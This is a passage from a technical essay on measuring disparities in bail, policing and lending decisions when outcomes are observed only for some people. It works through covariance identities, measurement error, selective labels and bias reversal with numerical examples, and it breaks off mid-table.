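The full model and the reduced model in that benchmark both learn from frisked people, so comparing them doesn't show any error they share. The hidden features are also limited to what the police department chose to put on a form, and officers' unwritten impressions could matter more. The 0.7 points are therefore a reasonable guide to the effect of losing important information, but the error could be larger.

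The results are also less robust for parts of the city than for the whole city. Jung and colleagues found that in the precincts where almost everyone stopped was non-white, an average error of 0.7 points could mean that the true disparity is in the opposite direction from the estimate, or about ten times as large.

### What the records must contain

Besides unconfoundedness, the procedure needs outcomes for every kind of person it scores. A model trained on frisks can't reliably estimate the risk for a type of pedestrian whom officers never frisk. New York's officers frisked many low-risk people, so the data include outcomes for them, but a bank that refuses every applicant below a certain credit score has no repayment records for those applicants. The outcome also has to match the purpose of the decision. A frisk usually makes clear whether the person had a weapon. In a lending audit, the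 auditor would replace the probability of a weapon with the expected amount repaid or the expected profit.

Some of this is easier when outcomes are measured independently of the decisions. *Improving flood detection with large-scale dashboard camera data* uses risk-adjusted regression to study flood reports to 311, the city's non-emergency line. The "decision" is whether a census tract has a 311 report, and the "risk" is the share of the tract that a model predicts is flooded. The regression adds one demographic feature at a time, such as the white share of residents, to test whether reporting rates differ between equally flooded areas. Cameras can pick up a flood whether or not anyone reports it, so the outcome does not depend on reporting in the way that finding a weapon depends on a frisk.

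Police records are harder to work with. Grossman and colleagues applied the method to stops in California in 2022. They excluded searches that officers had little choice about, such as those following an arrest, because they were auditing discretion. Officers made discretionary searches of 20% of the Black people they stopped, 15% of the Hispanic people and 9% of the white people. The researchers trained a separate model for each police agency, using only data from searches, to predict whether officers would find contraband. At equal predicted risk, officers still searched Black and Hispanic people considerably more often than white people. Grossman and colleagues call the results suggestive and not proof of an illegal disparate impact at any particular agency.

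The way officers recorded the features is one reason for caution. Gaebler and Goel, who used the same source, point out that California officers record many of them only when they carry out a search. A model can be trained on those features for people who were searched, but the fields are blank for everyone else it has to score. New York officers filled in a form for every stop, whether or not they frisked the person, but they did so afterwards. An officer who had just frisked someone had a motive to tick "suspicious bulge", and if that happened often, some of the features included in the model as reasons for the frisk were justifications added after it.

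## Error from imperfect predictions

Suppose an auditor has true outcomes for a random sample of people, including some who did not get the favourable decision, and trains a model on them to predict everyone else's outcomes. Past decisions did not affect whose outcomes were recorded, so the only error comes from imperfect predictions. Medical audits can come close to this, because a clinician can read any patient's file and record whether the patient had the disease.

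Labelling is slow, though, taking 2 to 15 minutes for each medical image according to *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference* (Gao and Gronsbell, 2025). An audit without predictions can also need many labels. In an example from *Can I Trust My Fairness Metric?* (Ji, Smyth and Steyvers, 2020), an algorithm detects 95% of the true cases in one group and 90% in the other. If the smaller group is a fifth of the data, and a fifth of each group are true cases, an auditor needs at least 96,000 labelled people for a 95% chance of measuring that 5-point gap to within one point.

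A disparity is a difference between averages, so predictions can be far off for individuals and still give the right disparity if the errors cancel out. Errors related to the decision or to the group do not cancel out.

### The covariance identity

To calculate the outcome-conditional disparity, the auditor needs three averages for each group: E[T], the share released; E[Y\*], the share who would commit misconduct; and E[T Y\*], the share who were released and would commit misconduct. Arnold and colleagues write the two release rates in terms of these averages:

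release rate among people with Y\* = 1: E[T Y\*] / E[Y\*]

release rate among people with Y\* = 0: (E[T] − E[T Y\*]) / (1 − E[Y\*])

The records contain T for everyone, so E[T] can be computed directly. For the other two averages, a plug-in estimate replaces Y\* with the predicted probability p(X). We assume for now that the model is as good as its inputs allow, so that p(X) is exactly the share of people in the group with features X for whom Y\* = 1. Then E[p(X)] equals E[Y\*], and only the average of the product can be wrong.

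Among people with the same X, the definition of covariance gives E[T Y\* | X] = E[T | X] × p(X) + Cov(T, Y\* | X). Averaging over everyone in the group gives the main identity:

E[T Y\*] = E[T p(X)] + E[Cov(T, Y\* | X)]

The last term is the error in the plug-in estimate of E[T Y\*]. It is negative if, among people with identical records, those the judge released would commit less misconduct than those the judge detained.

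The term is zero when X determines T. If the auditor's X includes every input the algorithm uses, everyone with the same X gets the same recommendation. T then doesn't vary among those people, so its covariance with any other variable is zero. This is true of the earlier example of low-risk and high-risk defendants if the auditor can see the two categories. The model predicts 20% for the 70 low-risk white defendants and 50% for the other 30. These predictions reveal little about what any one defendant would do, but 20% of 70 is 14, exactly the number of released white defendants who would commit misconduct. The predictions also give the correct number for Black defendants, so the plug-in estimate of Δ is the correct 18 points.

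### When the judge saw more than the auditor

Human decision-makers usually have information that the auditor lacks. Suppose there are equal numbers of white and Black defendants. Judges release 75% of the white defendants, and 24% of those released commit misconduct. They release 65% of the Black defendants, and 40% of those released commit misconduct. If judges released everyone, the misconduct rates would be 30% for white defendants and 50% for Black defendants.

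| Out of 100 defendants in each group | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Would commit misconduct | 30 | 50 |
| Would commit misconduct, and released | 18 | 26 |
| Would behave well | 70 | 50 |
| Would behave well, and released | 57 | 39 |

Among defendants who would commit misconduct, the judges release 60% of white and 52% of Black defendants, a gap of 8 points. Among those who would behave well, the judges release 81% and 78%, a gap of 3.4 points. With m = 0.40, the true Δ is about 5.3 points.

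Now suppose the auditor's model has only one input, the defendant's group. It predicts 30% for every white defendant and 50% for every Black defendant. For white defendants, E[T p(X)] is 0.75 × 0.30 = 0.225, while the true E[T Y\*] is 0.18, so the average covariance is −0.045. For Black defendants, the average covariance is 0.26 − 0.325 = −0.065. The plug-in release rates are 75% for white defendants and 65% for Black defendants whatever the outcome, since dividing 0.225 by 0.30 gives back 0.75. The auditor therefore reports the raw gap of 10 points, which is nearly twice the true disparity.

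The size and direction of this error follow from the identity. If c is a group's average covariance and μ its misconduct rate, the plug-in estimate misstates that group's weighted release rate by

c × (μ − m) / (μ × (1 − μ))

This comes to +2.1 points for white defendants and −2.6 for Black defendants. The difference, 4.7 points, is the error in Δ. If the groups had the same misconduct rate, μ would equal m in both and Δ would be right, although its two parts could still be wrong. When the rates differ and judges' extra information is useful in both groups (c is negative), the plug-in estimate always overstates the disparity against the group with the higher misconduct rate. An auditor of the New York bail decisions who used such a model would report the whole 6.8-point release gap instead of Arnold and colleagues' 4.2 points.

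Adding features helps if the judge used them or something closely related to them. A feature that predicts misconduct but is unrelated to the judge's decision makes the predictions more accurate without reducing the average covariance. Predictive accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how far a plug-in estimate is from the true value.

Gao and Gronsbell give a more direct remedy. For plug-in rates to be consistent, prediction errors need only average zero within each group and be uncorrelated with the decision there, even if the model is not right at every X. The auditor can ensure both by fitting a separate model for each group with the decision as an input. In the bail example, the model would predict 24% for released white defendants and 48% for detained white defendants, and 40% for released Black defendants and 69% for detained Black defendants. Even without any other features, the plug-in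 estimate of Δ would be exactly right.

This remedy needs outcomes for people who received each possible decision. In an audit of real bail judges, detained defendants have no outcomes, so the auditor can't learn the 48% or the 69% this way. The remedy is also unsuitable for risk-adjusted regression, which needs each person's risk before the decision. If the risk estimate were based partly on the decision, it would appear to explain the decision.

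The usual calibration check does not reveal the problem. The group-only model is perfectly calibrated, since 30% of white defendants and 50% of Black defendants would commit misconduct, as it predicts. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017) similarly notes that someone who wanted to favour one group could add noise to that group's algorithmic scores and refit them to the outcomes, and that no comparison of scores with outcomes could then show whether the scores had been manipulated. Comparing predictions with outcomes separately by group and decision does reveal the problem in the group-only model. Released white defendants commit misconduct at a rate of 24%, not the predicted 30%, and released Black defendants at 40%, not 50%.

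### Two kinds of error in risk-adjusted regression

For the risk-conditional disparity, missing information can be much less harmful. Suppose judges' decisions follow a straight line:

T = a + b × Black + f × R + other influences unrelated to race or risk

R is the defendant's risk given what the judge saw, f is the change in the release rate per unit of risk, and b is the disparity the auditor wants to measure. The auditor has only an estimate of R, and the kind of error in that estimate determines whether the estimate of b is biased.

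Epidemiologists face the same question when they estimate people's exposure to pollution or radiation. *Challenges and pitfalls in analyzing, reporting, and interpreting health effects* distinguishes classical error, where the measurement varies around the true value, as with an unreliable instrument, from Berkson error, where the true value varies around the measurement, as when everyone in a group is assigned the group's average. *Measurement error in time-series analysis* cites a radon study that assigned the area average to people who had no measurement of their own. If the area averages are exact and exposure varies by the same amount within every area, this does not bias the coefficient in a simple regression.

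A risk model with incomplete features also assigns everyone with the same recorded features their average risk, and their true risks vary around it. If the model includes group, the differences between true and predicted risk average zero within each group at every level of predicted risk, so they add scatter to the regression but do not bias b or f. The auditor still needs some variation in predicted risk within groups. The group-only model gives everyone in a group the same predicted risk, so the regression can't separate predicted risk from group.

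This result depends on the straight line. Suppose a judge releases everyone whose risk is below 30%, and the auditor's model predicts a 25% risk for each of 100 white and 100 Black defendants. Every white defendant has a true risk of 25%, while half of the Black defendants have a true risk of 10% and half 40%. The judge releases every white defendant and half of the Black defendants, so the auditor finds a 50-point disparity at equal predicted risk, although the judge applied the same cut-off to everyone. If the release rate instead fell from 100% at zero risk by one point for each point of risk, the judge would release 75% of both groups and the auditor would correctly find no disparity.

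Logistic regression, which Jung and colleagues used in 2019, is also nonlinear in risk, so it lacks the same protection. *Adjusting for Berkson error in exposure in ordinary and conditional logistic regression* (Oraby, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2023) addresses how to correct for Berkson error in such models.

Estimation noise is the other kind of error. A model trained on a limited number of cases gives somewhat different predictions from one trained on another sample of the same size, and this variation is closer to classical error. Let r be the within-group reliability of the predictions, the share of their variance within each group that reflects real differences in risk. *Quantifying the short-term effects of air pollution on health* gives the standard formula for the best linear guess at a true value from a noisy measurement. Applied within a group, it is

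best guess of risk = (1 − r) × group's average risk + r × predicted risk

Substituting this for R in the judges' line shows what happens to the regression. The coefficient on predicted risk shrinks from f to f × r. The group coefficient becomes

b + f(1 − r)d

where d is the Black group's average risk minus the white group's. If f = −1, r = 0.7 and d = 0.10, the extra term is −1 × 0.3 × 0.10 = −0.03. Judges who treated equally risky defendants identically would appear to release Black defendants at a rate 3 points lower.

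To see where the 3 points come from, suppose average risk is 30% among white defendants and 40% among Black defendants, and take one person from each group with a predicted risk of 35%. The best guess of true risk is 33.5% for the white defendant and 36.5% for the Black defendant, and the judges respond to that 3-point difference. Risk explains the entire raw gap of 10 points in this example, but the regression removes only 70% of it.

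In the New York frisk data, noise in the risk predictions would instead understate the gap in frisk rates between Black and white pedestrians, because white pedestrians were the riskier group. Controlling for risk raised the gap by about 2 points. If the reliability were 0.7, the increase should have been about 3 points, so the reported gap of 15 points would be slightly too low. The true reliability is probably higher, since the model was trained on several hundred thousand frisks.

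An auditor can measure the noise by training two models on separate halves of the training data and correlating their predictions within each group. This correlation estimates r for a model trained on half the data, so it understates r for the full model. The auditor can also detect noise by comparing predictions with new outcomes. Among people with very high or very low predicted risks, average outcomes are closer to the group's average than predicted, and the slope of outcomes on predictions within a group is about r instead of 1.

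The auditor can use the same comparison to recalibrate the predictions separately for each group, replacing each prediction with the outcome rate among new cases in that group that received the same prediction. The remaining error is then of the harmless averaging kind. Bootstrapping the whole audit does not correct the error, because every resampled model is noisy too.

The formula applies only to a regression on group and predicted risk. According to *A toolkit for measurement error correction, with a focus on nutritional epidemiology*, the bias can go in any direction when several variables are noisy, even in a linear model. The formula may therefore not hold once an auditor adds other imperfectly measured controls.

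### Miscalibration by group

Some prediction errors are systematic. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* defines scores as calibrated across groups if, among people with the same score, outcomes are independent of group. A model can be calibrated for the whole population but not across groups, like the model that omits sex and overstates women's risk.

If the model overstates one group's risk by k at every level, that group's coefficient in the regression shifts by −f × k. If f = −1 and the model overstates women's risk by 0.05, judges who released men and women of equal risk at equal rates would seem to favour women by 5 percentage points. If the judges released women at a rate 5 points lower than equally risky men, the audit would find no disparity. The audit therefore understates how harshly judges treat a group whose risk the model overstates.

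Prediction errors can also distort plug-in estimates. In an estimate of the gap in average outcomes, equal errors in the two groups cancel, but the difference between unequal errors carries over into the estimate. A theorem in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* shows this for labels filled in by a model. Ji and colleagues prove that when an auditor estimates an algorithm's accuracy from the algorithm's own recalibrated scores, the error in the expected accuracy gap is at most the sum of the two groups' average calibration errors. An average calibration error of 2 points in each group could therefore misstate the gap by up to 4 points, which is a lot if the true gap is 5.

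To detect miscalibration, the auditor can divide people into bins by predicted risk and compare the groups' outcomes within each bin. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) does this with 20 bins of equal size and calculates the covariance between outcome and group in each. Suppose a bin contains equal numbers of white and Black defendants, all with predictions near 30%, and 25% of the white and 35% of the Black defendants commit misconduct. The covariance is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.025, whereas a calibrated model would give zero.

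The paper also averages the covariances over all the bins, but positive and negative values can cancel out. An auditor should therefore check each bin, especially those near the decision-maker's cut-off, where an error in risk is most likely to change which people the audit compares.

### Yes-or-no predictions and soft labels

Converting each probability into a yes or a no, so that the data look like ordinary outcomes, can ruin an otherwise correct audit. In the example with low-risk and high-risk defendants, the probabilities are 20% and 50% and the true Δ is 18 points. If the auditor labels everyone above 40% as a future offender, all the defendants labelled harmless are low-risk and released, and all those labelled offenders are high-risk and detained. Release rates are then equal between the groups within each label, so the auditor reports a disparity of zero. With a cut-off of 60%, no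 one is labelled a future offender, and the auditor reports the raw gap of 20 points.

The conversion creates errors that are related to the judge's decision. Half of the high-risk defendants would behave well, but the 40% cut-off labels them all as offenders, so the count of harmless people leaves out every harmless person the judge detained.

A similar problem arises when people's groups are unknown. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (2026) uses counterexamples to show that if an algorithm's designer assigns each person to their most likely group, equalising decisions between the assigned groups generally does not equalise them between the actual groups.

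The auditor can compare the share of yes labels in each group with the group's average predicted probability. At the 40% cut-off, the auditor labels 50% of Black defendants as offenders, but their average predicted probability is 35%. For white defendants the figures are 30% and 29%, which are close even though many of the individual labels are wrong. Passing this check is therefore weak reassurance, and the auditor should also test whether the disparity changes with the cut-off.

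It is simpler to keep the probabilities. Computer scientists call them soft labels when they stand in for yes-or-no outcomes. A defendant with a 20% risk counts as one-fifth of a person with Y\* = 1 and four-fifths of a person with Y\* = 0. Within each group, the estimated release rates are

among people with Y\* = 1: sum of T × p / sum of p

among people with Y\* = 0: sum of T × (1 − p) / sum of (1 − p)

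Sharma, Koç and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels*, use the first formula to find how accurate a classifier can be at a given level of fairness. They prove that the error in the estimated gap between groups shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of people. The proof assumes that the soft labels are the true probabilities and that decisions come from applying cut-offs to them. These assumptions make the covariance term zero, so the proof doesn't extend to a judge with private information. They tested soft labels from an ordinary logistic regression in one experiment, but they leave most of the theory of noisy soft labels to future work.

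### Errors shared with the audited algorithm

An auditor often has the same records as an algorithm's developers and may build a very similar model, so both models can make the same mistakes. Suppose that in the low-risk and high-risk example, the true risk in the high-risk category is 50% for white defendants but only 30% for Black defendants. The algorithm does not use race and recommends detention for everyone in the category. The auditor's model does not use race either, so it assigns all 80 high-risk defendants the average risk, 37.5%.

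Risk-adjusted regression finds no disparity, just as if the auditor had used the algorithm's own score. But in recommending detention, the algorithm treats Black defendants with a 30% risk the same as white defendants with a 50% risk. The plug-in estimate is closer but still too low. Among defendants who would behave well, it puts the gap in recommended release rates at 19 points, when the true gap is 26. The auditor's X determines T here, so the covariance term is zero and the remaining error comes entirely from p(X) being wrong for people whom the algorithm treats harshly.

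Using the algorithm's own scores to fill in missing outcomes carries the same risk. Ji and colleagues do this after recalibrating the scores separately for each group, using a three-parameter curve fitted to a small set of labelled cases. In one test, on a neural network and the Adult census dataset, they estimated the gap between men and women in true positive rates, the share of true cases that the algorithm detects. With 200 labels, the average error was 16 points using the labels alone and 4 points with the recalibrated scores. But their uncertainty intervals tended to become too narrow as they added labels, probably because the curve had the wrong shape.

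Gao and Gronsbell tested that method on simulated data in which the audited model's performance varied by group and by one other feature. The method substantially understated the gap in true positive rates, making the audited model look fairer than it was. The 95% confidence intervals contained the true gap only about 70% of the time with 400 labels, and less than 40% of the time with 1,000, because the extra labels narrowed the intervals but left them centred on the wrong value.

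Close agreement between the auditor's predictions and the algorithm's scores is a reason to check for shared errors, but two accurate models would also agree. The auditor needs outcomes that neither model has used, ideally from a new random sample, broken down by group and recommendation. In the example, among defendants whom the algorithm would detain, these outcomes would show misconduct rates of 50% for white defendants and 30% for Black defendants, while both models predicted 37.5% for each group.

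## Error from outcomes seen only for some people

Few auditors have a random sample of true outcomes, so most train their models only on people whom past decision-makers selected. If those decision-makers relied on information that helps predict the outcome but is missing from the records, the model can be wrong for the population even if it is perfectly accurate for the people selected.

### Origins of the problem

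The statistical problem is old. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) connects it to work on selectively observed data by the economists James Heckman (1979) and Charles Manski (1989). Lenders have also long tried to estimate whether rejected applicants would have repaid their loans, a practice called reject inference.

Himabindu Lakkaraju, Jon Kleinberg and three colleagues named this problem in their 2017 paper *The Selective Labels Problem*, which examined whether an algorithm could make better bail decisions than judges. The records show what defendants did only if a judge released them, so they cannot be used to check the algorithm's decisions to release people whom judges detained. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes facing the same problem as a graduate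 student advising a microlender. He could check the algorithm's refusals against the repayment records of approved borrowers, but not its approvals of people whom loan officers had turned down. Predictions could not reliably replace the missing outcomes, because officers may rely on unrecorded factors that he calls "intangibles".

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2017), a companion study of bail by the same five researchers, found that judges seem to respond to noise as if it were signal. When a judge detains people because of an irrelevant impression, an auditor has fewer outcomes to study, but those outcomes are not misleading.

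### The size of the bias

Take everyone with the same recorded features x. Let s be the share whom past decision-makers selected, μ₁ the outcome rate among those selected, and μ₀ the rate among the rest. The true rate for the whole group, μ, is a weighted average:

μ = s × μ₁ + (1 − s) × μ₀

With enough data, a model trained only on selected people learns μ₁. Subtracting μ gives its error:

μ₁ − μ = (1 − s) × (μ₁ − μ₀)

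The bias equals the share of people who were not selected times the difference in outcome rates between selected and unselected people. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy, 2022) rearranges this identity to give the true rate. The bias is zero if past decision-makers selected everyone, or if selected and unselected people with the same features have the same outcome rate (unconfoundedness).

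The judges in the earlier example released 75% of white and 65% of Black defendants. Among white defendants, the misconduct rate was 24% for those released and would have been 48% for those detained. The bias is 0.25 × (24 − 48), or −6 points, so the model predicts 24% when the true rate is 30%. Among Black defendants, the corresponding rates were 40% and about 69%, and the bias is −10 points.

The model understates risk in both groups, but by 4 points more for Black defendants, partly because the judges detained a larger share of them and partly because the judges' hidden information separated good risks from bad more sharply among them. Either difference alone would have made the bias larger for Black defendants. If the separation had been 24 points in both groups, the difference in release rates would still have produced biases of −8.4 points for Black defendants and −6 for the other group.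 If the release rate had been 75% in both groups, the difference in separation would have produced biases of −7.1 and −6.

For police frisks, the error has the opposite sign. Officers select people who look dangerous, so the model overstates risk. Suppose frisked people in New York were one percentage point more likely to be armed than unfrisked people with the same records, a large difference when only 1.7% of frisks found a weapon. With frisk rates of 44% for white and 57% for Black pedestrians, and each group treated as a single cell, the model would overstate risk by 0.56 points for white pedestrians and 0.43 for Black pedestrians. This difference between the groups would add only about a quarter of a point to the 15-point disparity that Jung and colleagues reported, because frisk rates rose so slowly with risk. The error in the disparity could be larger if the information missing from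 the records predicted weapons much better for one group than for the other.

### The two-cell example with selected outcomes

In the two-cell example, a judge released every low-risk defendant and detained every high-risk one. An auditor of that judge would have no outcomes for high-risk defendants. Suppose instead that an algorithm recommends those same decisions (T), and the auditor's records come from earlier judges (D), who released every low-risk defendant and some high-risk ones.

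The true misconduct rate in the high-risk category is still 50% for both races, but half the people in it have a 30% risk and half have a 70% risk. The judges could tell the two groups apart using information missing from the records, perhaps whether the defendant had a stable home. They released everyone with a 30% risk. Of those with a 70% risk, they detained every Black defendant but only two-fifths of the white defendants.

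| High-risk defendants, out of 100 defendants in each group | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| 30% risk, released | 15 | 25 |
| 70% risk, released | 9 | 0 |
| 70% risk, detained | 6 | 25 |
| Misconduct rate among those released | 45% | 30% |
| True misconduct rate in the category | 50% | 50% |

The auditor's model therefore predicts 45% for high-risk white defendants and 30% for high-risk Black defendants. It still predicts 20% for low-risk defendants, correctly. The plug-in estimates for the algorithm are:

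| Gap in recommended release rates | True | Estimated |
|---|---|---|
| Among defendants who would commit misconduct | 20 points | 11 points |
| Among defendants who would behave well | 17 points | 24 points |
| Weighted average (Δ) | 18 points | 20 points |

The auditor counts 35 harmless Black defendants in the high-risk category when there are only 25. The algorithm would detain everyone in this category, so the auditor estimates a release rate of 53% for harmless Black defendants when the true rate is 62%. The same error leads the auditor to count 15 future offenders in the category instead of 25, which raises the estimated release rate for Black offenders to 40% when the true rate is 29%. The estimates for white defendants are off by less than 3 percentage points.

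Δ is off by only about 2 points because the errors in its two parts mostly cancel. Someone who read only the average would think the audit had worked, even though the estimate for harmless defendants is 7 points too high.

Risk-adjusted regression does much worse. The algorithm treats defendants with the same true risk identically, so the risk-conditional disparity is zero. But a straight-line regression on group and predicted risk estimates a disparity of 32 points against Black defendants, because the algorithm seems to detain Black defendants at a 30% risk and white defendants only at 45%. Separate bins for each level of risk would at least show that no bin above 20% contains both groups, so the data allow no comparison there.

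### Why held-out tests do not reveal it

The usual way to check a model is to hold back some cases during training and compare its predictions with their outcomes. Here the held-back cases must also be released defendants. The model predicts misconduct rates of 45% and 30% for the high-risk category, and the auditor finds the same rates in the held-back cases. The model passes the check for each race and each category. A bigger test set would make this result more convincing, but it would still exclude defendants who were not released.

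The records would be the same whether none or all of the 25 detained Black defendants would have committed misconduct if released. The true rate could be anywhere from 15% to 65% for high-risk Black defendants and from 36% to 56% for high-risk white defendants. To narrow these ranges, the auditor needs further assumptions or other data, such as the rotation of judges that Arnold and colleagues used to estimate misconduct rates in New York.

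Ulichney and Coston (2026) note in *Beyond the Training Distribution* that auditors cannot directly test from the observed data whether selection depended only on recorded features. Auditors can partly test another requirement, that every kind of person had some chance of selection, by looking for kinds of people with few or no observed outcomes.

Doctors decide whom to test for a heart attack partly on clinical information that is not in the electrocardiogram, so a model that uses only electrocardiograms has the same problem as the auditor's. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), which studies such models, cites work by Corbin and colleagues showing that evaluating a model only on tested patients can substantially misstate its performance among all its intended patients. In credit scoring, *Fighting Sampling Bias* (2024) found that reject inference had only modest potential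 to improve the scores. Correcting the evaluation helped more, raising profit by about 8% when the lender used the corrected evaluation to decide how many applicants to accept. Although this result concerns profit rather than disparity, it suggests that an evaluation limited to accepted applicants can be wrong enough to change decisions.

Hidden selection also affects comparisons of accuracy between groups. Rambachan and colleagues examined personal loan applications to a large Australian bank. When they ignored hidden selection, a benchmark credit score looked more accurate for higher-income applicants than for lower-income ones. They then calculated how much hidden selection would be needed to eliminate this difference across all applications, so readers can judge whether that much is plausible.

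This error has higher legal stakes now that the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy. Liu and colleagues warn that accuracy figures based only on observed outcomes may be too high where accuracy matters most, for instance if the people denied bail would not have reoffended. A developer could document such figures in good faith even though they leave out everyone whom past decisions excluded.

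### When harsh decisions make the model lenient

In the two-cell example, the judges were harsher on high-risk Black defendants, so the model rated those defendants as safer than white ones. In *Bias In, Bias Out?*, Rambachan and Roth (2020) call this bias reversal and prove that it holds generally, contrary to the common belief that a model trained on prejudiced decisions must inherit the prejudice.

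Their main case is police searches. Officers see the recorded features, the person's race and something unrecorded, such as behaviour. They search white pedestrians whose probability of carrying contraband is at least c, and Black pedestrians whose probability is at least c − τ, where τ measures the officers' prejudice. A larger τ brings more low-risk Black pedestrians into the data, so the contraband rate among the Black pedestrians searched falls, and so does the risk that a model predicts for Black pedestrians with any given features. Predictions for white pedestrians do not change. If τ is so large that officers search every Black pedestrian, the model's predictions for them have no selection bias.

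In hiring and bail, prejudice leads to fewer observed outcomes for the disfavoured group, not more, but the result is the same. For example, a prejudiced manager hires only the most impressive Black applicants, who then perform well, and the model predicts that other Black applicants with similar records will too. The theorem describes how one group's predictions change as prejudice grows, and does not establish that the model favours that group overall.

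Three conditions must all hold: outcomes exist only for selected people, the prejudice is a different threshold, and the decision-makers have relevant information that the data lack. The training label also matters. If the model predicts the officers' decision to search, or if its developer records "no contraband" for everyone who was not searched, more prejudice makes Black pedestrians look riskier, and the model does inherit the bias. Replacing missing outcomes with zeros works differently in bail, because detention hides misconduct. In the two-cell example, it would lower the estimated misconduct rate for high-risk Black defendants from 30% to 15%.

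Rambachan and Roth tested the theory on New York police searches from 2008 to 2013. They used the officers' stated reasons for each stop to estimate the chance of finding contraband, then removed the searches below a threshold. To simulate increasing prejudice, they varied the thresholds by race, raising the Black share of the remaining searches from 80% to 95% while always keeping half of the searches. They then trained models without the stated reasons. As the simulated prejudice increased, fewer Black pedestrians appeared in the riskier half of the predictions. That number rose with prejudice when the models instead predicted the search itself or treated missing outcomes as zeros. The outcomes were real, but the prejudice was designed to follow the theory, so the exercise shows that the effect is large enough to detect in realistic data, not that New York's officers behaved this way.

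Bias reversal means that prejudice in past decisions can cause an audit to overstate disparities. If past decision-makers set a stricter standard for Black people, and the groups are otherwise alike, risk-adjusted regression finds the disparity but exaggerates it, because the model underestimates Black people's risk relative to white people's. An audit of a new algorithm is more vulnerable because it can attribute to the algorithm a disparity that came from the earlier judges, as in the 32-point result above.

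Rambachan and Roth show that if the model isn't allowed to use race, the gap in predictions can move in either direction, depending on whether the Black people at the margin of selection have recorded features more typical of Black or of white people. They leave open what happens when discrimination comes from stereotypes, or from noisier judgments of one group, rather than from a different threshold.

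### Measuring fairness on the wrong population

Selection can distort an audit even if past decision-makers had no hidden information. In that case, the model's predictions are right for every set of features, but the people with recorded outcomes are still an unrepresentative mix.

Suppose the earlier judges released the same numbers of high-risk defendants as before, 24 white and 25 Black, but chose them at random. The auditor measures the algorithm only on released defendants. Among harmless released defendants, the algorithm recommends release for 56 of 68 white defendants and 40 of an expected 52.5 Black defendants, a gap of 6 points, while the true gap is 17 points. Many of the harmless Black defendants whom the algorithm would detain are missing from the audit because the judges detained them.

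Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*, prove that an algorithm adjusted to look fair on data with outcomes for only some people can remain unfair in the full population, to the same group that past decisions disadvantaged. This can happen when past decision-makers held that group to a stricter standard. For example, a bank might approve creditworthy applicants with weak-looking records from one group but only those with strong-looking records from another. The second group's recorded outcomes then come from people whom any algorithm would readily approve, so the developer underestimates how often the algorithm refuses good applicants from that group.

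They illustrated this with New York's police stops. They trained a model to predict who had a weapon and set a threshold for each group so that it would wrongly target 11% of the innocent people stopped in each group. When they reweighted the stops to match the city's population by race and precinct, this share stayed at 11% for white people but rose to 14% for Black people, 15% for Black Hispanic people and 20% for white Hispanic people.

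The direction of the result is more credible than the exact percentages, because the reweighting assumes that, within a precinct and racial group, the other recorded features are as common among residents as among people stopped. Those features include the officers' reasons for suspicion, which would not apply to most residents.

Kallus and Zhou find that bias persists and Rambachan and Roth find that it reverses, but these findings don't conflict because they concern separate errors. Hidden information makes the predictions wrong for people with given features, while an unrepresentative sample gives the wrong weight to each set of features. An auditor who scores the whole population avoids the weighting error but not the prediction error.

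### Filling in only the missing outcomes

An auditor may prefer to keep the recorded outcomes and use predictions only for people who have none. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* works out what this does to measured fairness. For each group, let r be the share of people whom the decision-maker rejected and ε the average prediction error among them, predicted minus actual. The filled-in data then misstate the group's outcome rate by r × ε, and they misstate the difference between groups 1 and 0 by

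r₁ε₁ − r₀ε₀

A 10-point error in the predicted rate among rejected applicants shifts a group's overall rate by 1 point if the bank rejected 10% of the group, but by 6 points if it rejected 60%. An audit can therefore misstate the disparity between two groups with different rejection rates even when the predictions are equally accurate for both.

In the earlier example, judges released 75% of white and 65% of Black defendants. If the model uses only race, ε is −24 points for white defendants. Their r is 0.25, so the product is −6 points. For Black defendants the product is −10 points. The filled-in data therefore put the groups' misconduct rates 16 points apart instead of 20. These biases are the same as before because a model that is exactly right for released defendants makes all of its errors on detained ones.

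The effect on the outcome-conditional disparity is larger. Filling in detained defendants' outcomes at the released defendants' rate assumes that judges could not tell good risks from bad within a group. The estimated Δ is therefore again the raw gap of 10 points instead of the true 5.3, even though the outcomes for most of the population are real.

Leaving out the people without outcomes is even worse. Equality of opportunity is a criterion that compares how often qualified people in each group get the favourable decision. It always appears to be satisfied when measured only on accepted people, because all of them got that decision. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* simulates a lending market with three algorithms that were designed to limit disparity but could measure it only among accepted applicants. Among people who would repay, the true gap in approval rates between groups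 ended at 30 to 41 points under these algorithms, compared with 38 points under an algorithm that did not account for fairness. When one of the three was given every applicant's true outcome, its gap was 5 points.

The paper's own method, which fills in missing outcomes and steers the lender to approve more of the kinds of applicant it usually rejects, reached 3 points. The simulation assumes that decisions depend only on recorded features, so outcomes for accepted applicants help predict outcomes for similar rejected ones. A lender can meet that condition by letting an algorithm make the decisions and recording everything it uses, but an auditor working from old human decisions can't change how they were made or recorded.

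## Error from recorded outcomes that miss the target

Label error is a mismatch between the recorded outcome and the one the audit is about. It can make an audit wrong even when the records contain an outcome for every defendant, as they would if judges released everyone. In one form, the recorded outcome is a proxy for the true one, as an arrest is for an offence. In the other, the past decision changed the outcome, as when a social worker's visit to a family prevents the harm that the auditor wants to predict.

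More data and a better model don't remove the error that arises when recorded outcomes differ from the target. A model trained on arrests estimates the probability of arrest, and a larger dataset brings its estimates closer to that probability, not to the probability of an offence. Held-out tests don't reveal the error either, because they compare predictions of arrest with other recorded arrests.

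### Arrests as a proxy for offences

Suppose 100 white and 100 Black defendants have the same risks of committing a new offence, but police arrest half of the white offenders and three-quarters of the Black offenders. An algorithm trained on arrests recommends detention for anyone with at least a 25% risk of arrest.

| Risk of offending | Defendants in each group | Offenders in each group | Risk of arrest if white | Risk of arrest if Black |
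|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40 | 8 | 10% | 15% |
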